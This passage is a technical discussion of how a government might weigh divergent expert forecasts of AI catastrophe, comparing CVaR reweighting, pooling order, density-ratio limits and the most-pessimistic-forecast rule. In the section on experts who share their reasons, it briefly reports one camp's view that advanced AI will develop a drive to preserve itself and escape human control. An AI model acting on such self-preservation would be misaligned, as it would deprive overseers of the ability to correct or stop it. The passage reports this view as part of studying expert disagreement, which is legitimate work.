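Papayiannis and Yannacopoulos (2022), in *Convex Risk Measures for the Aggregation of Multiple Information Sources*, pool experts' models differently, around a central distribution as close as possible to all of them. Under the measure of distance they emphasise, and with a single numerical loss, this distribution averages the experts' losses at each percentile instead of their probabilities. Since CVaR is itself an average over percentiles, the CVaR of the central distribution equals the average of the experts' own CVaRs, which is 41.6 on the panel. The method suits quantities such as insurance claims better than extinction,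 because it would turn the panel's all-or-nothing forecasts into a range of partial catastrophes, such as a loss of 20, which no expert on the panel thinks possible.

### Both orders in practice

The same choice arises in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring high rewards. The program may face both chance events and uncertainty about which model of its environment is right. *EPOpt* (2016) trains a policy on many simulated models and uses CVaR as a less pessimistic alternative to preparing for the worst model. *A Bayesian Risk Approach to Data-driven Stochastic Optimization* (2016) reweights models as one might reweight experts. It applies measures such as CVaR to expected costs across the possible values of an unknown parameter, weighted by their probability given the data.

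Eriksson and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, give a reason for this order. They argue that a self-driving car is nearly deterministic, so most of the uncertainty comes from missing information rather than chance. The same may be true of uncertainty about an AI catastrophe, if the outcome depends mainly on how hard advanced AI is to control, which people do not yet know. Their results were mixed, though, and in an option-pricing experiment they judged the CVaR version overly cautious.

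Another advantage of reweighting experts is that the pessimism fades with evidence. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, apply CVaR across models and show that the resulting underestimate of rewards shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the amount of data, so four times as much data halves it. By contrast, reweighting outcomes stays pessimistic even when the right model is known, as long as outcomes still depend on chance.

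Other researchers pool predictions before applying CVaR. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies CVaR to the total reward, whose distribution combines chance and uncertainty about the model. In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) trained an ensemble of neural networks to predict the rewards of a small off-road car, pooled their predictions, and chose actions by the CVaR of the pooled distribution. The car reached speeds more than 10% higher, with less than half as many failures during training. The method also gradually relaxed limits on the car's actions, so these results don't isolate the effect of pooling first.

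Stachowicz and Levine pool their networks' predictions because they want the car to avoid situations in which the networks disagree. Pooling has this effect because the networks predict many levels of reward, and disagreement about the level spreads out the pooled distribution. If one network predicts a certain loss of 20 and another a certain loss of 80, pooling them produces a gamble that neither predicted. Stachowicz and Levine call the resulting difference between the pooled CVaR and the average of the separate CVaRs the "ensemble CVaR gap". When there are only two outcomes, disagreement does not spread out the pooled forecast in this way, because any mixture of yes-or-no forecasts is another yes-or-no forecast.

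Something similar happens if several disasters depend on the same disputed probability. Suppose ten AI systems could each cause a disaster, and every expert thinks the systems would fail independently. If all ten experts put the probability at 16.3% for each system, the average in the worst fifth of cases is 3.4 disasters. If the experts instead give the divided panel's forecasts, the average is 6.1, because the 50% and 70% experts expect many systems to fail. The disagreement therefore affects the result even when the government pools first, provided that it pools the forecasts for the total number of disasters and not just for each system. Human extinction can happen only once, so this does not help with the two-outcome case.

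Qian and colleagues compared two rules by simulating 300 days of trading with randomly chosen sets of four US stocks. The rule that applied CVaR across expected losses earned an average of 0.096% a day, compared with 0.088% for the rule that prepared for the worst plausible distribution, but its returns varied somewhat more. The researchers drew no general conclusion from this. Governments cannot run a comparable test on AI catastrophe, so the choice of order has to rest mostly on argument.

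### The case for pooling first

Suppose each starting weight is the government's degree of belief that the expert is right. By the rules of probability, the government's own probability of catastrophe is then the weighted average of the forecasts, 16.3%, and expected loss depends on the panel only through that average. A Bayesian, who represents all uncertainty by probabilities, will therefore say that once the government has pooled the forecasts, it has no second layer of uncertainty to consider.

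This is easier to see across many unrelated decisions, half with a unanimous panel and half with a divided one, all with an average forecast of 16.3%. If the weights are accurate, catastrophes will be equally common in both halves. A government that reweights experts with k = 2 restricts only in the divided half. Each time, it accepts a loss of 15 to avoid an expected loss of about 8.2, so it is worse off by 6.8 on average, and the experts' disagreement brings no benefit to offset this. The average is less compelling for a decision that nobody will repeat, but the Bayesian can answer that 16.3% is still the government's best estimate for the single case.

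This argument supports pooling but not applying CVaR afterwards. A government that pools and then minimises expected loss would let development continue in both halves. It needs a further reason to reweight the pooled outcomes, such as a dislike of catastrophe that the loss of 100 does not already reflect.

If the government uses CVaR, it must choose whether to pool the experts' distributions first or to apply CVaR to each one and then average the results. Van Oosten and Wang consider rules that average the experts' separate risk figures, possibly after rescaling the losses. Such an average always equals the same measure applied to one combined distribution only if the measure is an expected loss on the same rescaled losses and the combined distribution is the pooled one. CVaR with k above 1 is not such a measure, so the two orders can give different figures.

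It can also be hard to decide where to draw the line between the layers. Suppose that all ten experts say 16.3% and give the same explanation. They see a 20% chance that advanced AI will be very hard to control, in which case the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Otherwise it is 1.6%. Reweighting the experts with k = 5 leaves the figure at 16.3%, because they agree, while reweighting the two hypotheses raises it to 75%. The calculations differ only in what the government treats as a separate view, not in the facts or anyone's beliefs. Pooling first gives about 81% whether the separate views are experts or hypotheses.

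I wouldn't draw so strong a conclusion from one example if the problem were rare, but most thoughtful forecasts of AI catastrophe rest on hypotheses of this kind.

### The case for keeping the layers apart

The Bayesian argument assumes that the weights are beliefs. Giving each expert on the panel a weight of one tenth is only a convention for treating them equally, and a government may have no settled view about who is more likely to be right. If so, the 16.3% figure results from that convention, and it is reasonable to ask how much it changes when the weights do. Reweighting experts shows this, with k limiting how much the weights can change.

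Another reply is to accept the weights but allow different attitudes to chance and to ignorance. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) argue that CVaR guards against bad outcomes for a fixed distribution, but offers no protection if the true distribution lies outside the range that the reweighting allows. They therefore combine CVaR with a worst case over a set of plausible distributions, because they consider neither sufficient alone. The two settings can vary independently, so the rule includes ordinary expected loss, CVaR with a known distribution, and worst-case expected loss as special cases.

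The smooth ambiguity model, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed in 2005, is the best-known way in economics to separate the attitudes. It applies a curved function to each expert's expected loss before averaging, so that high forecasts count for more. If the function is the square, the government averages the squares of the ten forecasts and takes the square root, which gives 28.2% for the divided panel and 16.3% for the unanimous one. Like reweighting experts, this method responds to the spread of the forecasts, but every forecast above zero still affects the result.

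This works only if the two attitudes differ, as *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* shows for a family of rules based on exponentials.

Such a rule measures a risky loss by $R=\frac{1}{\theta}\ln E[e^{\theta L}]$, where a higher θ means more caution. If the government calculates $R_j$ from each expert's forecast, then applies the same formula across the experts, the exponential and the logarithm cancel:

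$$\frac{1}{\theta}\ln\sum_j w_j\,e^{\theta R_j}=\frac{1}{\theta}\ln\sum_j w_j\,E_j\big[e^{\theta L}\big]$$

The right-hand side is the same measure applied to the pooled distribution. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) finds that when the caution at the two layers matches, the two-layer calculation reduces to a single one based on the pooled forecast, so disagreement again drops out of the calculation. A government that uses these rules and wants to respond to disagreement must be more cautious about which expert is right than about chance. Whether that extra caution is rational depends on the axioms of choice, which a later section discusses.

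Van Oosten and Wang's method applies CVaR to both experts and outcomes without the perverse effect of averaging separate CVaRs. The government shifts weight among the experts, pools their forecasts under the new weights, and then reweights the outcomes. With a limit of 2 at each step, the divided panel's forecast rises from 16.3% to 31%, then to 62%. The unanimous panel's forecast stays at 16.3% in the first step and rises to 32.6% in the second. The difference of about 29 points is the extra caution due to disagreement. Setting the limit at either step to 1 leaves the weights at that step unchanged, so the government reweights only at the other step.

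This construction lets a government state its dislike of catastrophe and its doubt about the experts as two separate numbers. The difficulty about experts and hypotheses remains, because the first step still depends on what counts as a separate view. The government should therefore decide how to group the views before it sees which policy each grouping favours.

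## Weighting the forecasts and limiting how far the weights may move

To reweight experts, a government needs comparable forecasts, a starting weight for each expert and a value for k. Mistakes in these inputs matter more than they would in an ordinary average, because reweighting relies heavily on the highest forecasts. Suppose the panel's expert who forecast 50% misread the question and would otherwise have answered 10%. Correcting this lowers the pooled forecast from 16.3% to 12.3%, and the reweighted figure at k = 5 from 60% to 45%.

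### Making the forecasts answer one question

Two forecasts are comparable only if they concern the same event, period and policy. Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The survey had three rounds and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. One of the risks was "dangerous capabilities", such as an AI's ability to deceive people or design weapons. The experts who assessed it estimated, on average, a 21.5% chance that it would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and organisations added no new safeguards.

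This is much higher than the Forecasting Research Institute's medians of 2% and 10% by 2100, but the threshold for a catastrophe is far lower. A million deaths would qualify, and so would a financial loss of more than 100 billion dollars with no deaths. The institute's threshold is the death of over a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with the higher threshold produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. A government that treated 21.5% and 0.35% as forecasts from one panel would see a sixtyfold disagreement, even if the forecasters had identical beliefs. Reweighting would then shift weight toward whoever had answered the question with the lowest threshold.

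Forecasts also depend on the policy that experts assume. When the experts imagined "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks, their average for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. If some members of a panel silently assume such efforts and others do not, part of their disagreement is about what governments will do. A government choosing a policy should not treat that part as uncertainty about the danger. In the running example, *p* is the probability of catastrophe without restrictions, so only forecasts that assume no restrictions belong on the panel. Even a stated assumption can be ambiguous. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of the efforts short, and they acknowledge that experts may have pictured different policies.

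Converting a forecast from one date to another requires an assumption about how the risk changes over time. Suppose an expert gives a 10% chance of catastrophe within the next decade, and the government wants a forecast for 2100. If the risk stays the same every year, the probability by 2100 is about 54%. If nearly all of the danger lies in the next decade, while people are still learning to control much more capable systems, it stays close to 10%. Restrictions break even at 30% in the running example, so this assumption alone could decide the policy. It is much better to ask the expert for a 2100 forecast directly.

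When the government can't ask, it can show how it converts the forecast by splitting it into steps. It might multiply the 21.5% by the probability that a disaster big enough to count for Saeri and colleagues would go on to kill 800 million people. If that second probability were 1%, an invented figure, the result would be about 0.2%, within the range from the tournaments. Most of the remaining disagreement would probably be about the second probability, so the government would know to ask about it.

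### Experts who share their reasons

Averaging forecasts works well when the forecasters make independent errors, because some guess too high and others too low. Shared errors do not cancel. If the errors of every pair of forecasters have correlation ρ, averaging *n* equally good forecasters reduces the variance of the error only as much as averaging this number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

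With ρ = 0.5, ten forecasters are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and even a million are worth no more than two.

AI experts may well share errors. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them and found that their beliefs clustered into two camps. One camp sees AI as a controllable tool. Its members tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that humans can always switch them off, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. The other camp sees advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. If an expert's forecast follows mostly from one of these views, a panel of ten might hold little more than two opinions.

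The camps are only a rough description, though. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and some correlations in the map of beliefs are as low as 0.25, so many experts must hold mixed views. Field also found that experts who knew less about AI safety concepts worried less, and suggested that some of their scepticism may come from unfamiliarity. This may not justify giving sceptics less weight, because people who already find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it, so the causation could run the other way. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came through a single fellowship, where they may have picked up shared assumptions.

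On the panel of ten, grouping experts who share an argument can lower or raise the figure. If the experts at 50% and 70% rely on the same argument, the government could count them as a single view at 60%. That leaves nine equally weighted views, and the figure at k = 5 falls from 60% to 42%. If instead the four most optimistic experts rely on one argument, merging them leaves seven views and raises the figure to 64%. The government should therefore look for shared arguments at both ends of the panel, since searching only one end would bias the result.

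The 241 language models in Kauk's study are an example of how giving every forecaster equal weight can go badly wrong. The models came from 33 developers, but 18% of their explanations referred to sources such as surveys, researchers or forecasters, which fits Kauk's suspicion that they echo published polls. If a government added them to the panel as 241 extra experts, each giving a probability of 10%, they would hold 96% of the starting weight, and the figure at k = 5 would drop from 60% to about 12%. The human experts' disagreement would almost disappear from the calculation without anyone having offered a new argument.

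Counting all the models together as one extra expert gives 56%. Even this may give them too much weight if they only repeat forecasts that the panel already reflects. But Kauk found that the typical model's estimate rose with price, from 7.0% for very cheap models to 13.2% for expensive ones, which copying does not obviously explain. Kauk leaves open whether the more capable models have information about their own abilities. If they do, they deserve some weight of their own, but far less than 241 votes.

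### Equal weights and track records

Equal weights are simple and let the government avoid arguing about which experts are best, but some experts are better than others. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested a method that weights experts by performance. Each expert first answers questions from their own field whose answers the analysts know or will soon know. In one study, experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella, giving a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The analysts then gave more weight to experts whose ranges were accurate and narrow.

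The evidence comes from 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 such questions. The researchers set weights using 80% of the questions in each study and tested them on the rest. Performance weights scored better than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. The differences between experts also seem to be real. When the researchers randomly shuffled answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times, 20 of the original panels had a higher average accuracy than 95% of their shuffled versions, compared with the two or three expected by chance.

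The gain in accuracy from performance weights was smaller than these results may suggest. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors typically 1.65 times as large as those from performance weighting, and 1.46 times as large as those from pooling the experts' full distributions with equal weights. These figures suggest that errors from equal-weight pooling were only about 1.13 times as large as those from performance weighting. Most of the improvement over averaging medians therefore came from pooling full distributions, which doesn't require track records.

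The weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 questions, eight experts received some weight in at least one of the 560 possible choices of training questions. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0 to 1 depending on which questions were chosen. Cooke and colleagues conclude that their tests support the method in general, not any particular set of weights. Unstable weights are a serious problem if reweighting comes afterwards, because an expert who starts with zero weight stays at zero for every k. A government that uses performance weights should give everyone on its panel some minimum weight.

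For AI catastrophe, the bigger difficulty is finding suitable test questions. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 now, so the closest substitute is short-run accuracy on related subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute compared this accuracy with long-term forecasts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Of the 172 questions in its 2022 tournament, 38 had known answers. The correlations between participants' accuracy on those 38 and their forecasts of long-term risks were all close to zero.

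Both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given 2.3% and the domain experts 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, the domain experts gave an average of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%. I think the experts, who tend to worry more about AI, therefore deserve a little more weight on one part of the catastrophe question, how soon AI will become very capable. The benchmark results are almost no evidence about whether very capable AI would escape human control, which much of the disagreement is about. The two groups were also about equally accurate over all 38 questions.

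Without that correlation, the government can't use this record to decide which long-term forecasts to prefer, though some may still be more credible than others. The choice matters a great deal, as the table shows. When the weight of the two gloomiest experts changes in the table, the other eight share the difference equally.

| Starting weights | Pooled forecast | Reweighted, k = 2 | Reweighted, k = 5 |
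|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 16.3% | 31% | 60% |
| Two gloomiest experts halved | 10.8% | 20.5% | 40% |
| Two gloomiest experts doubled | 27.2% | 51.5% | 70% |

A government that uses reweighting still has to argue about the weights. Halving the top two weights lowers the figure at k = 5 from 60% to 40%, because the most pessimistic fifth of the weight now includes most of the weight on the 20% forecast. At k = 2 it also reverses the policy, because the figure falls from 31%, which is high enough to justify restrictions, to 20.5%, which is not.

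### The limit as an allowed error in the weights

A government that doubts its starting weights can set k to the largest factor by which it thinks any of them might be too low. With ten equal weights, k = 5 means that any one expert might deserve up to half of the total weight. If the government could not defend giving any expert more than 30%, it should choose k = 3, which gives a reweighted figure of 43%.

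This limit is easier to discuss than a tail level, because officials can argue about how much weight the gloomiest expert could possibly deserve, but few people have views on whether α should be 0.67 or 0.8. However, the answer depends on the size of the panel. With ten experts, k = 10 gives all the weight to the gloomiest one, while with the 1,321 researchers from the 2023 survey, it means averaging the highest 132 answers.

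In a large panel, the limit also assumes that many weights could be wrong in the same direction. At k = 5, the government must believe it possible that the 264 gloomiest researchers all deserve five times their starting weight and the rest deserve none. This would be extremely unlikely if the weights were wrong independently. It is more plausible if the researchers belong to camps that share reasons, because a whole camp could be right. Shared reasons therefore make a large k defensible, although they also make a headcount misleading.

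Pelessoni, Vicig and Zaffalon (2009), in *The Pari-Mutuel Model*, derive the same rule from betting. A bookmaker who thinks that an event has probability *P* raises the price of a bet on it from the fair price *P* to (1 + δ)*P*, but never above 1. If we treat these prices as upper limits on probabilities, the highest expected loss within those limits is CVaR, with k = 1 + δ. The bookmaker's commission, as a share of the price, is δ/(1 + δ), which equals the tail level α, so k = 5 corresponds to a commission of 80%. They remark that real commissions are often low, while tail levels in risk measurement should be fairly close to 1, so betting gives no guidance on how large k should be.

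Their formulas also give the minimum weight that the optimists keep. A group with starting weight *W* always keeps at least $kW-(k-1)$, if this is positive. At k = 5, the nine experts on the panel with the lowest forecasts must keep at least half of the total weight between them, but the lowest eight can lose all of theirs. The limit is therefore as asymmetric for experts as it is for outcomes, since it allows for a starting weight that is up to five times too low or too high by any factor.

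Robust Bayesian statistics has a more even-handed alternative, which is to calculate with a set of probability distributions when no single one can be justified. Cozman (2013), in *Robustness analysis of Bayesian networks with local convex sets of distributions*, lists disagreement among experts as one reason to do so. One such set is the density-ratio class, which DeRobertis and Hartigan introduced in 1981. *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference* (Wang, Evans and Nott, 2025) explains it in detail. The government sets a lower and an upper limit for each expert, chooses any number between them, and rescales the chosen numbers into weights that add up to 1.

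If the lower limit is the starting weight $w_j$ and the upper limit is $c\,w_j$, the ratio between two experts' weights can change by at most a factor of *c*. A group with starting weight *W* can then receive at most

$$\frac{cW}{cW+1-W}$$

With *c* = 5, the panel's two most pessimistic experts can have at most 56% of the weight combined, so the other eight keep at least 44%. The highest possible average forecast is 35.7%, compared with 60% under CVaR with k = 5. Both rules allow "a factor of five", but CVaR can reduce the other eight experts' weight to zero.

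Another advantage of the density-ratio class is that if the government updates every permitted set of weights on new evidence by Bayes' rule, the results form another density-ratio class. Wang and colleagues credit Larry Wasserman with proving that only these classes keep their form both when the weights are updated and when detailed possibilities are merged into broader ones. The CVaR limit does not keep its form under both operations, which will matter when the government revises its forecasts.

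Wang and colleagues also describe a way to choose the limits, and the same method would work for k. The analyst asks for a range of plausible values instead of a single number, then finds the smallest class that covers the whole range. For the panel, officials could state the highest weight they consider reasonable for each expert, divide it by that expert's starting weight, and set k to the largest result.

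### Other ways to limit the shift

Instead of capping each weight, the government can penalise the shift as a whole. Relative entropy measures how far the new weights $v_j$ have moved from the starting weights:

$$D=\sum_j v_j\ln\frac{v_j}{w_j}$$

It is zero when nothing has moved. With a relative-entropy penalty, a pessimist may choose any weights, but the government subtracts $D/\theta$ from the resulting expected loss, so that larger shifts cost more. If $L_j$ is the expected loss according to expert *j*, the highest value the pessimist can reach is

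$$\max_v\Big\{\sum_j v_jL_j-\frac{D}{\theta}\Big\}=\frac{1}{\theta}\ln\sum_j w_j\,e^{\theta L_j}$$

The right-hand side is the exponential rule from the discussion of two-layer calculations, applied to the experts' expected losses. The pessimist multiplies each weight by $e^{\theta L_j}$ and rescales. With θ = 0.08, the expert who forecasts 70% gets 80% of the weight, and the average forecast becomes 64.2%. Subtracting the penalty of 20.2 points leaves 44.1%.

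This avoids a sharp cutoff between experts who count and experts who do not, although the expert at zero keeps only 0.3% of the weight. But θ does not directly measure how wrong a weight might be, and its effect depends on the units of loss. If the government counted a catastrophe as 1,000 instead of 100 and left θ unchanged, nearly all the weight would go to the gloomiest expert. With CVaR, changing the units does not affect the new weights.

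A further option is to limit the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the new weights and equal weights, as Athanassoglou and Bosetti (2014), in *Setting environmental policy when experts disagree*, propose. With *N* experts, the limit is

$$\sqrt{\sum_j\Big(v_j-\frac1N\Big)^2}\le b$$

They show that this sets a ceiling on the total weight of any group of *m* experts:

$$\min\Big\{\frac mN+b\sqrt{\frac{m(N-m)}{N}},\ 1\Big\}$$

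Under CVaR, the corresponding ceiling is $km/N$ or 1, whichever is smaller, so every group's weight can grow by the same factor until it reaches 100%. The distance limit lets a small group's weight grow by a larger factor than a big group's. With ten experts and *b* = 0.632, one expert's weight can rise to 70%, seven times its starting value, while a pair's combined weight can rise to 100%, five times its starting value.

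The table compares the limits on the panel. I set the distance and relative-entropy limits just loose enough to allow the shift that CVaR makes at k = 5, which puts half the weight on each of the two gloomiest experts. Relative entropy is a fixed limit here, with no penalty deducted.

| Limit on the new weights | Weight of the gloomiest expert | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No weight above 5 times its starting value (CVaR) | 50% | 60% |
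| Euclidean distance at most 0.632 | 60% | 61% |
| Relative entropy at most 1.61 | 80% | 64% |
| Ratio between any two weights at most 5 (density-ratio class) | 28% | 36% |

The average forecasts in the first three rows are close together, so how the shift is measured makes little difference for this panel. Requiring the optimists to keep a substantial share of the weight, as only the last row does, makes a much bigger difference.

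### Solar energy experts and the distance limit

Athanassoglou and Bosetti applied their limit to a policy question about European funding for solar research. In 2010 and 2011, the ICARUS research project asked 16 European experts how much solar electricity would cost in 2030 if the European Union kept this funding at the current level, raised it by 50%, or doubled it. Current funding was about $165 million over five years. Two experts gave answers that contradicted the laws of probability, so the analysis used the other 14.

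The researchers then ran a model of the economy, energy and climate to estimate what cheaper solar power would be worth to the EU up to 2100. Solar power brought no benefit if it cost more than 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, less than 4 billion dollars at 7.5 cents, and 71 billion at 5 cents. They subtracted the cost of the research to get the net payoffs shown here, in billions of dollars. The lowest and highest payoffs are the limits of what any set of weights can produce.

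| Research spending | Equal weights | Lowest expected payoff | Highest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current level | 1.4 | −3.7 | 22.7 |
| 50% more | 7.8 | −5.5 | 33.3 |
| Doubled | about 20 | −7.4 | 70.9 |

Each of the lowest payoffs equals the cost of the research, so the most pessimistic expert expects the money to bring no benefit. For current spending, the payoff falls nearly this low, to −3.4 billion, once *b* reaches about 0.25. At that value, by the formula for groups, one expert can have 31% of the weight, and seven of the 14 can have 97%.

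To choose between the options, Athanassoglou and Bosetti averaged the lowest and highest expected payoffs for each value of *b*, giving the lowest more weight for a more pessimistic government. Doubling the budget was best across an extremely wide range of settings, so for most purposes the wide disagreement among the 14 experts did not affect the decision. Keeping the budget unchanged was best only for a government that was both very pessimistic and willing to ignore most of the experts. Raising it by 50% was never best.

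The result held for most subsets of the experts. But three experts held such different views that doubling the budget was never best on their forecasts alone, so a panel of only those three would have led to the opposite advice. No limit on the weights can correct for leaving experts off the panel, because the weights apply only to the experts on it.

Athanassoglou and Bosetti also describe a case in which their method can fail. One expert says that a container of water is freezing, and another says that it is boiling. If the decision-maker knows that one of them is right, a small *b* is a mistake, because it allows only mixtures of the two views. (They describe the mixtures as predictions of tepid water, but a mixture still predicts freezing or boiling, each with some probability, and only the average is tepid.) CVaR has the same limitation. On the panel of ten, a government with k = 5 never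 considers what would follow if the gloomiest expert were right, because that requires k = 10.

They also offer a reading of their method as a structured sensitivity analysis, for people who reject special rules for ambiguity. The government starts with equal weights, because better ones would take a lot of work and might cause political trouble, then checks whether the best policy changes as the weights move. If small movements change the policy, the government should think harder about the weights; otherwise it can act without settling what the weights should be.

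The same check works with k. On the panel, with equal weights, restrictions are the better policy when k is above about 1.9. If the two gloomiest experts have half their usual weight, the threshold rises to about 3.3. A government that thinks its weights could be too low by a factor of five would therefore restrict AI development in both cases. If it trusts them to within a factor of two or three, it has to decide how much weight the two gloomiest experts deserve, because the better policy depends on that weight.

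## Comparison with adopting the most pessimistic credible forecast

A government that adopts the most pessimistic credible forecast takes the highest catastrophe probability it considers defensible and applies it to every policy. Reweighting experts differs from this rule only in how pessimistic it is, and gives the same answer if k is large enough. The reweighted probability reaches the highest forecast once k is at least 1/w, where w is the combined starting weight of the experts who give that forecast. On the panel of ten, it rises from the pooled forecast of 16.3% at k = 1 to the highest forecast, 70%, at k = 10.

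The two methods require different judgements. To reweight experts, a government has to choose starting weights and a value for k. To find the most pessimistic credible forecast, it only has to decide which forecasts are credible, but a single decision can change the answer a great deal. Suppose an eleventh expert says 99%, and officials cannot agree whether to take this person seriously. Counting the forecast as credible raises the most pessimistic credible forecast from 70% to 99%. A government that reweights experts can compromise by giving the newcomer a starting weight of 1%, which raises the reweighted probability at k = 5 from 60% to about 62%.

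On the original panel, the choice between the rules rarely affects the policy. If restrictions halve the risk, a government that uses k = 5 imposes them whenever they cost less than 30, and one that uses the highest forecast imposes them whenever they cost less than 35. The two governments choose differently only when the cost is between 30 and 35. This range is much wider when the panel is large and includes a few extreme forecasts.

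### Outliers and the size of the panel

The table shows the effect of adding an expert who says 99%, with the same weight as everyone else, and the effect of removing an expert who says 70%. The panel of 1,000 has 100 experts at each of the ten forecasts in the panel of ten.

| Panel | Pooled forecast | Reweighted, k = 5 | Highest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten experts | 16.3% | 60% | 70% |
| Ten, plus one at 99% | 23.8% | 81.4% | 99% |
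| Ten, minus the one at 70% | 10.3% | 36.7% | 50% |
| 1,000 experts | 16.3% | 60% | 70% |
| 1,000, plus one at 99% | 16.4% | 60.2% | 99% |
| 1,000, minus one at 70% | 16.2% | 59.8% | 70% |

Reweighting gives a small panel little protection against an outlier. After the newcomer joins the panel of ten, they make up almost half of the most pessimistic fifth, which consists of 2.2 experts. When the expert at 70% leaves, the reweighted figure falls by more than the highest forecast does. On the panel of 1,000, the newcomer is one of about 200 experts in the most pessimistic fifth and moves their average by only 0.2 percentage points, whereas the highest forecast rises by 29 points on either panel.

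Adding people to a panel can raise its highest forecast but never lower it. Suppose that one AI researcher in 1,000 would put the probability of catastrophe at 99%. A random panel of ten has about a 1% chance of including such a person, and a panel of 1,000 has a 63% chance. A government that adopts the highest forecast will therefore tend to act on a higher probability if it consults more people, even if nobody has learned anything new about AI.

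In the 2023 survey, the middle 90% of answers went up to 70%, but Kauk notes that the full range was 0 to 100%. A government that adopted the most pessimistic credible forecast and counted every respondent as credible would have to treat catastrophe as certain. If only one of the 1,321 respondents had answered 100%, reweighting from equal weights would not give that figure until k reached 1,321.

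Earthquake researchers have faced a similar problem. Malhotra (2015) attributes the increasing uncertainty in estimates of US earthquake hazard partly to the growing number of expert opinions, and calls on researchers to reverse the trend.

The reweighted figure also tends to rise with the size of the panel, but it levels off. If a government draws experts at random from a large population with the panel's spread of forecasts and uses k = 5, the figure averages 46% for five experts, 51% for ten and 58% for 100, approaching 60% as the panel grows. Small panels give lower figures because they often include no one from the most pessimistic tenth of the population. A government that compares figures from panels of different sizes should allow for this effect.

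### Incentives to exaggerate

Experts usually care what the government does, and some may distort their forecasts to influence it. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to penalise them. Suppose all 1,000 experts on a panel believe the probability of catastrophe is 5%, but some want restrictions and are willing to say 100%. Restrictions become the better policy once the probability the government uses reaches 30%.

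| Rule | Experts who must say 100% |
|---|---|
| Pooled forecast | 264 |
| Reweighting, k = 2 | 132 |
| Reweighting, k = 5 | 53 |
| Highest forecast | 1 |

Under the highest-forecast rule, one dishonest or eccentric expert can change the policy. Under conditional value-at-risk at k = 5, changing it takes about one expert in 19. That is a substantial number of people, but a determined campaign could recruit them, and a group of researchers who share an outlook might already be that large. On a panel of ten, one exaggerator is enough at k = 5, because an answer of 100% raises the reweighted probability from 5% to 52.5%. At k = 2, the same answer raises it to only 24%.

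Under both rules, the figure is much easier to raise than to lower. On the original panel, an expert who believes 5% but reports 0% lowers the pooled forecast by half a percentage point and doesn't change the highest forecast or the reweighted figure at k = 5. If the same expert reported 100%, the reweighted figure would rise from 60% to 85%. Opponents of restrictions therefore have little reason to understate their forecasts, but good reason to argue that the most pessimistic experts should not be on the panel. Removing the experts at 50% and 70% would reduce the highest forecast to 20%, and development would continue.

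A government could reduce the problem by choosing its experts before it announces the rule, or by asking them to explain their forecasts. Having many experts and a moderate k is more effective than either measure.

### The case for the most pessimistic forecast

The main advantage of adopting the most pessimistic credible forecast is that the government does not have to weight the experts, which matters if it cannot justify any particular weights. Halving the weight of the panel's two most pessimistic experts lowers the reweighted figure at k = 5 from 60% to 40%, but the highest forecast stays at 70% as long as the government considers it credible.

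Heal and Millner (2017), in *Uncertainty and Ambiguity in Environmental Economics*, explain why such weights can be hard to justify. They plot twenty published probability distributions for how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. All come from respectable research groups, and many are quite different. To combine such estimates objectively, an analyst has to know how much the models depend on one another and how well each has predicted in the past. Election forecasters can do this with polls because they have the results of earlier elections.

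Economic models of climate damage have no comparable record. The world has warmed too little since the industrial revolution to tell clearly which model is right, and many important assumptions, such as future population, are scenarios that modellers enter by hand. Even a model that fits the past may fail in a future unlike it. Heal and Millner conclude that using a single distribution for everything mixes well-founded probabilities with largely arbitrary judgements, and they recommend considering decision rules that work with several distributions. These points apply at least as strongly to AI catastrophe. However, they support considering several forecasts, which reweighting also does, and give no particular reason to act on the highest.

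Another argument is that an average can hide the possibility that one expert is right, as in Athanassoglou and Bosetti's example of the water that is either freezing or boiling. Their remedy is to loosen the limit until either expert can receive all the weight. With CVaR and equally weighted experts, k = 2 is enough for a panel of two, but a panel of 1,000 whose forecasts all differ requires k = 1,000. If one researcher in 1,000 has understood a danger that the others have missed, a government using k = 5 will give the warning little weight, whereas one using the highest forecast will act on it.

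The rule selects the most pessimistic expert, who may not be the one with the insight. A researcher who alone has found a reason for reassurance has no influence under it. In the water example, a government that prepares only for boiling water is badly prepared for ice. The example is a good reason to check how each policy would turn out if each expert were right. It is a weaker objection to the pooled forecast than it appears, because the 16.3% already includes a one-tenth chance that the expert at 70% is right.

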